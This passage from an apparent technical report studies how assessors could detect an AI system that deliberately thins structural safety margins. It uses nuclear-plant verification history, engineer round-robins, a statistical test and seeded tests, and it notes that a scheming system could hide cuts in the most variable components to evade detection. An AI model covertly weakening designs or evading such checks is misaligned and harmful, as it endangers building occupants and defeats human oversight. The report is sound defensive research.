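They also recorded deviations, which were departures from standard procedure that had not led to a mistake in the design. In their final report, the verifiers called Class A and B errors findings, and grouped Class C and D errors with deviations as observations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives these totals, which for the whole programme run to the end of June 1983 and include its quality assurance audits:

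| Outcome | First ten piping models | Five further piping models | Whole programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 7 | 1 | 25 |
| Combined with a finding | 7 | 2 | 47 |
| Observation | 41 | 0 | 137 |
| Concern not upheld | 18 | 1 | 108 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total files | 73 | 4 | 321 |

About a third of all concerns were misunderstandings or otherwise invalid, although competent engineers had raised them. An assessor who runs a reference redesign should expect a similar share of false alarms, and possibly a larger one, because two designs of a component have more reasons to differ than two analyses of it. The totals count findings rather than faulty components, and one finding could cover anything from a single support to the re-evaluation of an entire building.

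None of the classes covers a thinned component. A recalculation would confirm its margin, and with no limit exceeded and no incorrect engineering, it would not qualify even as a Class C error. This was reasonable at Diablo Canyon, where the engineers were checking whether the plant met the criteria in its licence application. But they were not looking for thinning, so nobody can use the programme's results to estimate how often an independent check finds it.

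The checks did, however, find weaknesses that a reader of the calculations could have missed. The bolts holding a saltwater pump's motor were overstressed, and the original analysis had not evaluated them. Someone who follows a designer's calculations line by line may not notice that a bolt was left out, but an analyst who starts from the drawing has to decide what to do about it, as would a reference designer.

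### From a sample to the whole plant

The verifiers could widen the check in two ways. If they understood a problem and thought it might recur, they looked for it elsewhere, which they called additional verification. If they could not see why results differed, they took an additional sample. They did both for the piping. PG&E would review its drawings and the modelling of all remotely operated valves, and the verifiers would check a selection of that work. Cloud would also analyse five more piping models, and Teledyne would review the design of another five.

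They chose the extra models to cover types of piping missing from the first ten. They had planned to sample each design contractor's work separately, but gave this up for piping because different firms had reanalysed one another's work so often that authorship no longer distinguished one analysis from another. The same could happen with a design that several AI agents have revised in turn.

The five new analyses produced only four files, compared with 73 from the first ten. This does not show that the additional piping was better designed, because the verifiers did less follow-up this time, skipping it where clear differences in geometry or modelling could account for the results. The second sample still revealed a new type of problem. Some design analyses had not applied the correct factors for stress concentration at fittings, particularly at welded sockets.

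By then, PG&E had decided to check much more of the design. In 1982 it brought in the engineering firm Bechtel and expanded its own programme to cover the seismic design of all safety-related structures, systems and components. *Diablo Canyon Design Verification Program* (Dircks, 1982), a paper to the commission, reported that by that autumn the independent verifiers had raised 199 technical concerns, of which 13 were errors in the two serious classes, A and B. PG&E's internal programme had raised only 33, but 27 were in those two classes. The two lists overlapped, so the totals can't be added.

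PG&E had by then completed 344 modifications, including 257 to pipe supports. It told the commission's staff that most had come from its own programme, and that nothing it had found would have stopped a system from functioning in the Hosgri earthquake. PG&E had an obvious interest in both claims. It had also made some changes where it believed detailed calculations could have shown the original design to be acceptable. Still, the difference in serious errors suggests that much of the independent check's value came from the wider review that followed, which the commission's staff attributed partly to the verifiers' early findings.

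The final changes were far more extensive. PG&E's tables, as summarised by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cover 259 analyses of larger pipes and 4,556 supports. The company added or modified 2,883 of these supports, or 63 percent, but made only 16 changes to the pipes. Every pipe stress was then below its limit. Most of the highest stresses now came from heat, probably because the supports added to resist earthquakes had made the pipes stiffer and less able to expand. An assessor using a reference redesign should therefore compare margins for each type of load rather than assume that the heavier design is safer.

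### Checking the corrections

Once PG&E started reanalysing everything, the independent firms stopped pursuing the individual concerns from their first sample. Instead, they reviewed samples of the new work, using checklists and adding their own calculations where they thought it necessary. Their leaders said they had examined about 200 packages of calculations in detail, and Cloud's firm had sent almost 1,200 written requests for information.

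The verifiers still found problems in a sample of 18 new piping analyses. They opened four discrepancy files, three of them on valve modelling or weights, which had been one of the original complaints. None of the discrepancies put a component over its limit, but they show that a designer may repeat a type of mistake after being told about it. For the same reason, an AI system that corrects its design after a reference redesign would need a second check, preferably on components the first check did not cover.

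The Independent Design Verification Program's *IDVP Verification of Corrective Action for Equipment* (1983) includes an example of an overstated margin. PG&E's project team had calculated the permitted shear stress for a water tank's bolts as 0.62 times the steel's tensile strength, divided by 2. The code required dividing by 3, so the permitted stress was 50 percent too high. A bolt with a reported margin of 0.20 under the team's formula would have a true margin of minus 0.20. The tank's bolts happened to have enough reserve to pass with the correct formula, and the verifiers classified the mistake as Class C and considered it isolated.

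A check focused on whether the bolts passed would have missed this mistake. Applying both sides' methods to the same bolt would have exposed it, since one method would have given one and a half times the capacity of the other. The verifiers found it by reviewing the calculation, which suggests that careful reading is still worthwhile when the reader knows the code and can see the working.

For small pipes, the verifiers checked the design method separately from the components. PG&E had spaced many of the supports by standard rules, without analyzing each pipe in detail. The verifiers tested these rules on four hypothetical layouts, chosen to include common conditions and those likely to leave the least margin. They also inspected three runs of pipe, each about 150 feet long. The builders had followed the rules throughout, and stresses in the pipes were generally acceptable. But the rules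 did not allow for insulation, and nothing stopped engineers from using them in parts of the plant where the shaking might be too strong. A similar check would be useful for an AI designer that sizes components by a fixed procedure. An assessor could give the AI invented cases with known difficulties and find faults in the procedure without redesigning every component it had sized.

People sometimes disagreed about whether a shortfall was real. In April 1983, commission staff questioned eight overstressed joints in the roof of the turbine building. PG&E's team replied that the joints could carry their loads if the calculation allowed for the steel's ability to deform without breaking, which the criteria permitted. Class B was intended for this kind of answer. The answer may well have been correct, but an assessor who accepts a more favourable calculation only after the first one fails should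 ask whether the designer would also have used it on components that passed.

In August 1983, the commission's staff concluded that the combined effort had identified all significant design deficiencies. They recommended restoring permission to load fuel and run low-power tests, provided the remaining work was finished and verified. By then, only seven of the 25 findings were fully closed. Unit 1 began commercial operation in 1985.

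The verifiers traced most of the findings to information being lost or altered as it passed between design groups, and to poor documentation and interpretation of the design. The work had taken 15 years and involved two sets of earthquake criteria and many organisations. PG&E put more weight on changes in technology and requirements, while the commission's staff also blamed PG&E's management for not controlling the second seismic design tightly enough. An AI system that produces a design in days might avoid some of these problems, but others could reappear whenever one agent passes loads or dimensions to another. The error rate at Diablo Canyon is therefore a poor guide to the rate in AI-produced designs, though the types of error are more likely to carry over.

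### The dispute over the sample

Before the commission could decide on the licence, its appeal board had to consider objections to the check itself. These included claims that the verifiers "did not have statistically valid samples from which to draw conclusions", had not sampled every design group, and had checked only the inputs to PG&E's models without independently verifying the analyses.

According to the testimony that Zerbe attached, the verifiers chose their samples by engineering judgement, drawing on their experience of similar reactors and of how earthquakes affect them. They did not claim that the samples were statistical. For the non-seismic review, they picked three systems that together involved different engineering groups and many exchanges of information. One of these, which supplies the steam generators with water in an emergency, also featured often in studies of serious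 accidents. They were looking for errors that might be repeated elsewhere.

They had a stronger answer on the seismic design. The first sample had shown that a full review was necessary, and PG&E's new programme had replaced the original analyses, so that sample no longer had to represent the rest of the plant. But the same question applies to the new work, because the verifiers also sampled it by judgement. For example, they reviewed 22 analyses of supports for larger pipes, when PG&E's log listed between 6,000 and 7,000 supports.

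Cloud's engineers built and ran their own versions of the first ten piping models, so the complaint that the verifiers merely checked inputs does not apply to that work. It applies more to the later stage, when the verifiers mostly reviewed PG&E's calculations and did their own only where they saw a need. But they still reviewed methods, assumptions and results as well as inputs, and found errors in all four.

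Both sides had a point about sampling. Engineers who know where designs tend to go wrong can find a type of error sooner than a random draw would, and at Diablo Canyon ten piping models were enough to expose eight recurring problems. But nobody can calculate from a sample chosen by judgement how many faults remain in the unexamined components. Judgement also works best for finding honest mistakes, which tend to occur in the difficult parts of a design. If an AI system had thinned ten ordinary components out of 400, knowing where engineers usually make mistakes would do little to help find those ten.

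### Independent checks of bridges

The check at Diablo Canyon was an exceptional response to a known failure, but National Highways and the Texas transport department routinely require independent checks of some structures. Both rules specify who must check and what they must do, but they can't guarantee that the check will cover the part of the design that is wrong.

A separate firm reviewed the design of the pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in Miami, but in March 2018 the main span collapsed onto the road during construction, killing six people. Federal investigators attributed the collapse to errors in the designers' calculations of load and capacity at a connection between the truss and the deck, and faulted the reviewers for missing them. The reviewers had analysed the completed bridge but not the stages of its construction, and the span fell before the rest of the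 bridge was in place.

The calculations underestimated the demand on the connection and overestimated its capacity. Independent recalculation can find errors of this kind, but the reviewers would have had to analyse that connection at the right stage of construction. A reference redesign can miss the same kind of error if the requirements describe only the finished structure. The reference designer will then size a connection for that structure, and its margin may be similar to the submitted one. The assessor therefore needs to include temporary conditions in the requirements and treat connections as components that can be selected for redesign.

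## How large must a difference in margin be before it means anything?

The 15 percent threshold at Diablo Canyon suited two calculations of the same component. Two designs can easily differ by more than that because their designers made different choices, all of which may be sound. An assessor who finds a submitted margin of 0.02 beside a reference margin of 0.18 needs to know how often a gap that large occurs when nobody has thinned the margin. That depends mainly on honest variation, the spread between the results of competent, honest designers.

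### How far competent engineers differ

Researchers can measure honest variation with a round-robin study, in which many engineers work separately on the same problem. *Uncertainty caused variability in preliminary structural design of buildings* (Fröderberg and Thelandersson, 2015) reports a study in which 16 Swedish structural engineers were asked to do a structural check, a stability calculation and a load takedown for a five-storey concrete building. A load takedown adds up the loads that reach each column from the floors above. Although the task was fairly well defined, the engineers' highest figure for the load on one column was three times their lowest. Their figures for the forces involved in keeping the building stable varied even more.

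A factor of three between load estimates is much larger than the margins in the example structure. If the correct load on a column is 100 kN, and the lowest and highest estimates differ from it by the same ratio, they are about 58 kN and 173 kN. An engineer who took the lowest estimate and added a margin of 0.20 would provide a capacity of 69 kN, which is far short of the code even though nobody had deliberately thinned the column.

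Fröderberg and Thelandersson conclude that the uncertainty engineers introduce has a large effect on structural safety. They divide this uncertainty into two parts, one from the structural model and one from the loads. They want engineers to write down all their assumptions, including those that seem obvious.

The column loads in this Lund University study are demands. A reference redesign holds demand fixed, so variation in the loads doesn't affect the comparison when both designs use the same load. If the reference team does its own load takedown and the assessor compares only the finished sizes, the comparison includes all of that variation.

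Some of the variation comes from the design codes. The Structural Engineering Institute in the United States has run trials in which practising engineers solve the same design problem with the current code and a committee evaluates their answers. In the wind-load trials that *Wind Loading* (2010) describes, only half of the engineers properly accounted for pressure inside the building, and only a third for torsion or for the pressures in the end zones of the walls and roof. With a simpler method from another code, engineers got more accurate results in less than half the time. One trial used only a rectangular single-storey box, and Nuttall (2014) took its results as evidence that the code had become too complex.

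If two thirds of engineers get the end zones wrong, a typical reference designer will too, so a submitted design with the same omission will look normal and one that handles the end zones correctly will look generous. Reference designs show what engineers usually do, which may differ from what the code requires. The client can remove some of this variation by stating in the requirements how to treat internal pressure, or which of two permitted methods to use.

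Bürge and Schneider (1994), in *Variability in Professional Design*, had 32 experienced engineers analyse a relatively simple, well-defined structure and size its reinforcement, a step that a load takedown leaves out. They mainly reported how much the results varied. Reinforcement largely determines how much a concrete member can carry in bending, so this exercise is closer to a reference redesign than the one on the Lund building. Ideally, an assessor would have a similar exercise for each type of component in the submission.

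Simulation might help where nobody can recruit that many engineers. In *Simulation of human error in a design loading task* (1988), Stewart and Melchers modelled how people calculate the loads on a steel portal frame building, including the errors they make. The errors reduced structural safety, and survey data for the same task suggested that the model was realistic. A similar model for AI designers would first need data on which errors they make and how often.

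### How to run a useful round robin

*8-MW wind turbine tower computational shell buckling benchmark. Part 1* (Sadowski, Seidel and colleagues, 2023) is a good template. The organisers invited 49 specialists to analyse the top 36 metres of a realistic steel wind turbine tower. Twenty-seven sent in results, and the two lead authors each added their own. The organisers supplied the geometry, the steel and the design loads, but no guidance, and collected the answers on a standard spreadsheet. Participants didn't learn who the others were until shortly before the paper went to peer review.

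The later tasks left more to the participants' judgment. Participants began with the tower's mass, the reactions at its base and its movement under load, all of which follow closely from the data supplied. They ended with a buckling analysis that included imperfections in the shell. The only information about these in the brief was that the construction quality was "excellent" but not perfect, so each participant had to decide what shape and size of dent that implied. If a reference redesign used a similar sequence of tasks, an assessor could see where the designers begin to diverge.

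Sadowski and colleagues also used the simple tasks to identify obviously wrong submissions, which they would then exclude. Leaving these blunders in when measuring honest variation makes the spread larger and the comparison less sensitive. Removing them is reasonable only if the assessor also screens each reference design before using it, because otherwise blunders in the references will cause some of the alarms.

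The participants were unrepresentative of the profession. About 69 percent worked in universities, and half had no experience with wind turbine towers, although the median experience with shell structures was ten years. All used one of two software packages. They analysed a tower that somebody else had designed, so the exercise covers variation in method but not in how much steel designers choose to use.

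### The reserve that engineers leave out of habit

Variation in that choice is harder to study, because engineers seldom record why they left a particular reserve. Dunant, Drewniok and colleagues looked at the results instead in *Regularity and optimisation practice in steel structural frames in real design cases* (2019). In the steel building frames they examined, 36 percent of the mass was unused, mostly because engineers had specified larger sections than the loads required. An earlier study of real structures had put the figure at nearly 46 percent. Most of the excess came from engineers' apparent reluctance to take beams above a utilisation ratio of 0.8, which corresponds to a margin of 0.25.

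Not all of the unused steel was waste. Some was in members such as ties and trimmers, which a frame needs for stability or which carried loads the analysis left out, and some was in edge beams whose size was fixed by other constraints. Habit seems a likely explanation for the rest, since Dunant and colleagues found no correlation between a frame's average utilisation ratio and either its cost or how regular it was.

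They did find less unused mass where engineers had used design software, and most of the optimisation seemed to happen between the preliminary design and the tender. A reference design that stops at the preliminary stage will therefore tend to contain more steel than a submission that has been through the later stages. The assessor should ask both sides for the same stage of design. The Lund building was also a preliminary design, so its spread may be wider than that of finished designs.

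Nobody seems to have studied how widely AI-generated designs of the same component vary. Published results on structural agents mostly concern how many designs pass, which doesn't show how much the passing designs differ. A researcher could measure this simply by running several systems many times on one brief and recording the capacities of the designs. Repeated runs of a single system would probably understate the spread, because they share that system's tendencies. An assessor who counted ten such runs as ten independent references would be too confident in their average.

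### Putting a number on the spread

A test requires a single number for honest variation, here s, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of capacity across competent designers given the same brief. Using logarithms expresses the spread as a proportion of capacity. At s = 0.10, about two thirds of the designs have a capacity within roughly 10 percent of the typical value, whether that value is 120 kN or 12,000 kN.

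The Lund results give a rough upper value for s. If 16 results follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the highest and lowest are on average about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so a factor of three between the extremes implies an s of about 0.31. This value is imprecise because it depends on the two most extreme answers, and one misread drawing could have produced either.

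The value of s is unlikely to be much below 0.03. Luo and colleagues accepted differences of 2 to 3 percent between two solvers analysing the same structure, and two designers can differ by at least that much. A value of 0.03 is plausible only where the brief specifies nearly everything except the reserve.

Rounding to available sizes can account for a large share of s. Suppose square columns come in widths of 300 and 350 mm, so the larger has 36 percent more area, and suppose the area a designer needs is equally likely to fall anywhere between the two on a logarithmic scale. Rounding up then contributes a standard deviation of about 0.09, even if the designers agree on everything else. If the total s is 0.10, comparing the designers' target capacities before rounding would reduce it to about 0.05. The assessor must still check the final sizes, since a designer could report a high target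 and then round down.

### The test

From here on, 120 kN is the typical capacity that an honest designer would give a component of the example structure, with individual designs spread around it. The assessor has one submitted capacity, C, and k reference capacities with mean R, all evaluated by the same method and for the same demand. The test uses the logarithm of their ratio:

D = ln(C / R)

Because the demand is the same for C and R, C / R also equals (1 + the margin for C) / (1 + the margin for R). Margins of 0.02 for C and 0.20 for R give 1.02 / 1.20 = 0.85, and D is −0.163.

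An honest submission varies with standard deviation s, and the mean of k independent references varies with standard deviation s / √k. (This is exact for a geometric mean, and nearly so for an ordinary average when the capacities are close together.) Adding the two variances gives

standard deviation of D = s × √(1 + 1/k)

The assessor flags a component only when D is more than 1.645 of these standard deviations below zero, which keeps false alarms to 5 percent of honest components. Only shortfalls are flagged because a submission with more reserve than the reference is not a safety concern.

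With s = 0.10 and one reference, the standard deviation of D is 0.141 and the alarm point is −0.233, so a submitted design triggers the alarm only if its capacity is below 79 percent of the reference. For a reference of 120 kN, that means below 95 kN, which already fails the code. A component that passes the code can trigger the alarm only if the reference designer happened to provide more than 126 kN.

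A 15 percent cut lowers D by 0.163 on average, so the detection rate is

Φ(0.163 / (s × √(1 + 1/k)) − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table gives the results for five values of s. Its second column shows how far the submitted margin has to fall below a single reference margin of 0.20 before the assessor flags the component.

| Honest variation, s | Gap in margin that triggers an alarm | Detection rate, one reference | Detection rate, three references | Detection rate, unlimited references |
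|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 74% | 88% | 95% |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 31% | 41% | 49% |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 14% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.31 | 0.62 | 10% | 12% | 13% |

The gap between margins of 0.02 and 0.18 is therefore significant only if s is below about 0.06. At the spread of the Lund column loads, a 15 percent cut is almost undetectable, because the assessor would flag 10 percent of the thinned components, compared with 5 percent of the unthinned ones.

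Extra references have limited benefit because they improve the estimate of what a typical designer would provide but don't reduce the variation in the submission itself. Even if unlimited references showed that the typical capacity was exactly 120 kN, at s = 0.10 one honest designer in twenty would still submit a component below about 102 kN. A 15 percent cut lowers the typical component to this same alarm point, so only about half of the thinned components fall below it. Reducing s from 0.10 to 0.05 with a single reference improves detection far more than adding any number of references, and a tighter brief is probably cheaper than a second team.

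These rates somewhat overstate how often careful trimming would be detected. The formula applies the cut to the capacity the submitting designer would otherwise have chosen, and at s = 0.10 about 42 percent of the resulting components would have a capacity below 100 kN and fail the ordinary code check. A system that trims only as far as the code allows would avoid those failures. For a component with a capacity of exactly 102 kN, the detection rate with one reference is 24 percent, not 31 percent.

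The calculation also assumes that the assessor knows s. With three references for one component, the assessor could estimate s from how much they differ, but the estimate would be poor. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, the alarm point would have to rise from 1.645 to 2.92 estimated standard deviations. If three teams each redesign 20 components of a similar kind, the assessor can combine the estimates, and the alarm point falls to about 1.68, though the combined estimate still reflects the habits of only three teams.

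### What a false-alarm rate of 5 percent means in practice

Even a low false-alarm rate per component can make a false alarm likely across a whole sample. If an assessor redesigns 20 components whose margins nobody has reduced, and tests each at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the assessor will get one false alarm on average and has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one. A single flag in such a sample is weak evidence that anyone has reduced a margin.

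If the assessor made one reference design for each of the 400 components in the example structure, with s = 0.10, they would expect to flag about three of the ten thinned components and between 19 and 20 of the other 390. Only about one flag in seven would be on a thinned component. At Diablo Canyon, where the verifiers compared analyses instead of designs, only about a third of the concerns were invalid.

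The assessor can lower the false-alarm rate, but many more thinned components then go undetected. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the expected number of false alarms among the 390 falls to about four, and the detection rate falls from 31 to 12 percent. Holding the chance of any false alarm in a sample of 20 to about 5 percent requires a rate of 0.25 percent per component, which lowers the detection rate to only 5 percent. When the spread s is as small as 0.03, the assessor can use that same 0.25 percent rate and still detect about 85 percent of thinned components.

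It may make more sense to accept more false alarms. A flag only starts an investigation, so a false alarm takes some time but does not condemn the design. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the detection rate at s = 0.10 doubles to 62 percent, but the assessor would have to trace one in five honestly designed components. If tracing is careful, that could be worthwhile for a small sample of critical components but not for all 400.

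The assessor should choose the rate and write it down before seeing any results. An assessor who sees the differences first will be tempted to set the alarm point just beyond an inconvenient one so that it raises no alarm.

### Pooling the components

An assessor who can't tell whether one component is thin may still be able to tell whether a group of components is. Suppose every component in the submission has been cut by 15 percent, and the assessor redesigns 20 of them. Averaging the 20 values of D leaves the expected shortfall at 0.163, but if the components vary independently, the standard deviation falls from 0.141 to 0.141 / √20, or 0.032. The alarm point for the average is then a shortfall of about 5 percent. Even at s = 0.10 with one reference per component, the assessor would detect the 15 percent cut more than 99 percent of the time, and a uniform cut of 8 percent about 84 percent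 of the time.

The weak assumption here is that the components are independent. A cautious engineer is likely to be cautious about all 20, and averaging does not remove the effect of that habit. Suppose half of the variance in s comes from habits that affect all of a designer's work and half from choices about individual components. With one reference team, the standard deviation of the average is then 0.102 instead of 0.032, and the detection rate for a uniform 15 percent cut is about 48 percent. Three reference teams would raise it to about 62 percent. If the results will be pooled, dividing the 20 components among several teams is therefore better than giving them all to one.

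Pooling also does little to reveal a few thinned components among many sound ones. The sample of 20 may well contain none of the ten thinned components. If it contains one, thinned by 15 percent, the average shifts by only 0.008, far too little to notice. Pooling by type works better if the thinning follows a pattern. If all ten thinned components were roof connections, and the assessor redesigned and pooled those ten, the detection rate would be about 98 percent if their variation were independent, compared with 31 percent for each one alone.

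A statistical test on capacities cannot determine whether a pooled shortfall comes from removing waste or useful reserve. Dunant and colleagues count the spare capacity in a beam kept to a utilisation ratio of 0.8 as unused mass, and they regard efficient design as a key way to reduce the carbon footprint of buildings. Raising the ratio from 0.80 to 0.94 reduces the capacity by 15 percent. An AI system that did this throughout a building could be removing the waste they describe or the reserve that experienced engineers keep for late changes and imperfect fabrication, and the capacities would be the same in both cases.

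Other evidence may help explain a difference in margin. If the client asked for a light structure and the design documents gave reasons for a target utilisation ratio of 0.94, people could at least have challenged the reduction before construction. The location of the cuts is also informative. An engineer trying to save steel sensibly would trim members with well-known loads and keep more reserve where a load is uncertain or a failure would bring down other members. A cut that ignores these differences looks more like the work of an optimiser searching for the smallest size that passes. The client and a responsible engineer should decide whether the remaining reserve is enough, because they can consider what the building may have to tolerate later.

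All of these calculations also assume that the reference designers do not trim margins in the same places as the submission, because shared trimming would remove the difference the test is meant to detect.

### Measuring the detection rate with planted components

The detection rates above come from a formula, and an assessor may not know s or be able to trust the bell curve. A seeded test measures the detection rate directly. Somebody plants components with a known amount of thinning and counts how many the assessor finds. Software testers have long done something similar by deliberately inserting faults into a program and counting how many their tests catch.

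A person outside the assessment starts with a copy of a design whose margins are already well understood, reduces the capacity of, say, 20 components by 15 percent, and keeps a sealed list of them. That person also has to update the drawings and calculations so that every reported margin is correct, because a recalculation would expose any overstated margin. Each new size should look ordinary, because an assessor wouldn't need a redesign to notice a section that appears nowhere else in the building. In a frame, a thinner member attracts less load, so the person has to rerun the analysis after changing it.

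The assessor then follows the normal procedure without knowing which components are on the list or how many are. Once the assessor has submitted the conclusions, the two sides open the list. They estimate the detection rate as the share of the redesigned planted components that the assessor flagged, and the false-alarm rate as the share of untouched components flagged. The share of flagged components that were planted does not estimate the detection rate.

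Reference designers never see the submission, so an assessor can reuse their designs for a seeded test. The extra work is mostly preparing the altered copy and tracing the flags. A computer could test the arithmetic alone by subtracting 15 percent from each capacity in turn and repeating the comparison. The full exercise is worth doing because it also tests the human part of the procedure. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that an assessor will correctly flag a planted component and then accept a plausible explanation for it, as Rovai did with most of his suspicious satellites.

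Small seeded tests give only a rough answer. If the assessor finds 6 of 20 planted components, the estimated detection rate is 30 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 54 percent. Finding 31 of 100 would narrow the interval to 22 to 41 percent. The assessor could combine results from several projects to get a sample that large, provided the components, briefs and reference designers were reasonably similar.

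A seeded test can also give an estimate of how many thinned components the assessor has missed. Suppose the assessor finds 6 of 20 planted components and, in the same set of redesigned components, confirms 3 that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally hard to find, those 3 are about 30 percent of the unplanted ones, so there were probably about 10 and the assessor missed 7. With such small counts, the true total could easily be 5 or 20 instead of 10.

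If an AI system thins components deliberately, they may be harder to find than planted ones, because the system could choose components with the widest honest variation, where a low margin attracts the least attention. Suppose half of a structure's components have an s of 0.03 and the rest have an s of 0.10. A check with one reference would catch about 65 percent of thinned components planted at random, but only 31 percent if a system thinned only the more variable half. Detection rates should therefore be reported separately for each type of component, and the people who plant thinned components should try to hide some of them as well as they can.

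The altered copy is a hazard because it contains components deliberately made too thin and documents that make them look legitimate. Whoever runs the test should keep it separate from the project files and, before construction, check the hashes of the issued drawings against those of the approved design.

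## Do separate teams and differently trained AI systems make the same mistakes?

In a seeded test, the planted component is thin in only one of the two designs, so an assessor can find it by comparing them. But if the submitting system and the reference team overlook the same load, their margins will agree and both will be wrong. When designers who worked separately make the same mistake, it is called a common fault. The more often common faults occur, the less an assessor can conclude from agreement. Researchers have measured how often they occur in computer programs written by people and by AI, and in AI models' answers to questions, but apparently nobody has measured this for the design of physical components.

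### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read radar data, decided whether to launch an interceptor, and output that decision along with 240 intermediate yes-or-no results. An error in any of the 241 counted as a failure. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other, but let them consult any reference books, since separate companies might also use the same ones. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it was accepted.

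Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But on some tests, as many as eight programs failed. No program failed on as many as 1 percent of the tests. Even if all of them had, the chance of eight failing on the same test at least once in the million tests would have been less than 1 in 5,000 if their failures were independent.

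Joint failures in general were also much more common than independence predicts. Knight and Leveson, as quoted by Ganssle, reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Most of the programmers had only a few months' work experience, so experienced engineers might share fewer mistakes. Still, the experiment shows that keeping people apart does not by itself make their failures independent.

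Some advocates of using two programs had proposed running both on large numbers of test cases and accepting the output whenever they agreed, so that nobody would have to work out the correct answers. Knight and Leveson pointed out that two earlier experiments had done this and so could have missed any mistake that both programs contained. An assessor who treats matching margins as proof that a component is sound takes the same risk.

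### Why working separately is not enough

When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem they had found hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown mathematically that differences in difficulty within a problem are enough to make programs fail together, even if the programmers have no contact.

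Let t(x) be the proportion of all the programmers who might do the job whose programs would fail on case x. A program by a randomly chosen programmer fails on that case with probability t(x). Averaged over all cases, in the proportions in which they arise in use, its failure rate is E[t]. Now choose a second programmer independently. On case x, both programs fail with probability t(x) × t(x), because nothing connects the two choices. Averaging over all cases gives E[t²], and from the definition of variance,

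probability that both fail = E[t]² + Var(t)

The first term is the figure expected under independence. The second is the variance in difficulty between cases. Since a variance can't be negative, two such programs can never do better on average than independent ones, and they do equally well only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 cases are hard, that a program has a 10 percent chance of failing on each hard case (t = 0.1), and that no program fails on the rest. An average program then fails on 100 cases. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one case. They instead fail together on ten, because all their failures are among the same 1,000 hard cases. A majority vote of three programs reduces the failures from 100 to 28, whereas with independent failures it would reduce them to three. On cases that more than half of programmers get wrong,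 a majority vote fails more often than a single program. At t = 0.6, a single program fails on 60 percent of the hard cases and the majority of three fails on 65 percent.

Values that high do occur in engineering. In the wind-load trials, two thirds of engineers got the end-zone pressures wrong. If those engineers all made the same omission, two engineers chosen at random would both make it in four cases out of nine, both avoid it in one, and disagree in the other four. Four out of five pairs that agreed would therefore be wrong.

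Eckhardt and Lee count two programs as failing together even if their wrong answers are different. This makes sense for a control system that needs a correct output, but it overstates the problem for a comparison of two designs, because two different wrong answers still give the assessor something to investigate and only matching mistakes go unnoticed.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws every programmer from a single population, with one pattern of difficulty. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989), extended it to two populations, A and B, which might use different methods. Each has its own pattern of difficulty, so the chance that one program from each fails on the same case is

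E[t_A] × E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B)

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, both methods fail on the same case less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the example of 10,000 cases, suppose each method has 1,000 hard cases, and a tenth of its users fail on each. If both methods have the same 1,000 hard cases, two programs, one using each method, fail together on ten cases, as before. If the methods share 500 hard cases, the programs fail together on five. If they share 100, the overlap expected by chance, the programs fail together on one, the same as if their failures were independent. If they share none, the programs never fail together.

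The main theoretical reason to choose a reference team that works differently from the submitting system is that the two may make different mistakes. An engineer who sizes a strut with hand formulas may misjudge its buckling length, while one who relies on a finite-element model may represent a joint badly. These mistakes could easily affect different components. Errors in the shared brief or design code would still affect both designs.

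Small differences in working conditions probably aren't enough to keep separate teams from making the same mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the software development environment would do little to reduce the faults that cause joint failures. By analogy, two separate engineering firms that use the same textbooks and software may have difficulty with nearly the same problems.

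Checking both designs with the same tool can also make their remaining mistakes more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them. If both designers run the same code-checking program and correct everything it flags, the only mistakes left in either design are those the program can't detect. Knight and Leveson gave each student's program a different set of acceptance tests, so that one set wouldn't remove the same common faults from all of them.

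### AI coding agents repeat the experiment

Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents and ran the 48 programs that passed screening on a million random inputs. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed. About 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs had failed independently. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs.

One geometric mistake caused most of the joint failures. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. But if the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle whose diameter is the longest side also contains them. The programs therefore sometimes reported that three points did not fit when they did. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in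 programs written by models from several companies. In 158 pairs, the programs came from different agent systems and both failed on some inputs. In 87 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues note that geometry had also caused many of the common faults in the 1986 programs. The students and the AI systems went wrong in similar parts of the problem, though not necessarily with identical mistakes. This overlap suggests that replacing one of two AI designers with a person may not remove every common fault.

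Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took each group's majority result. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs. They present this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

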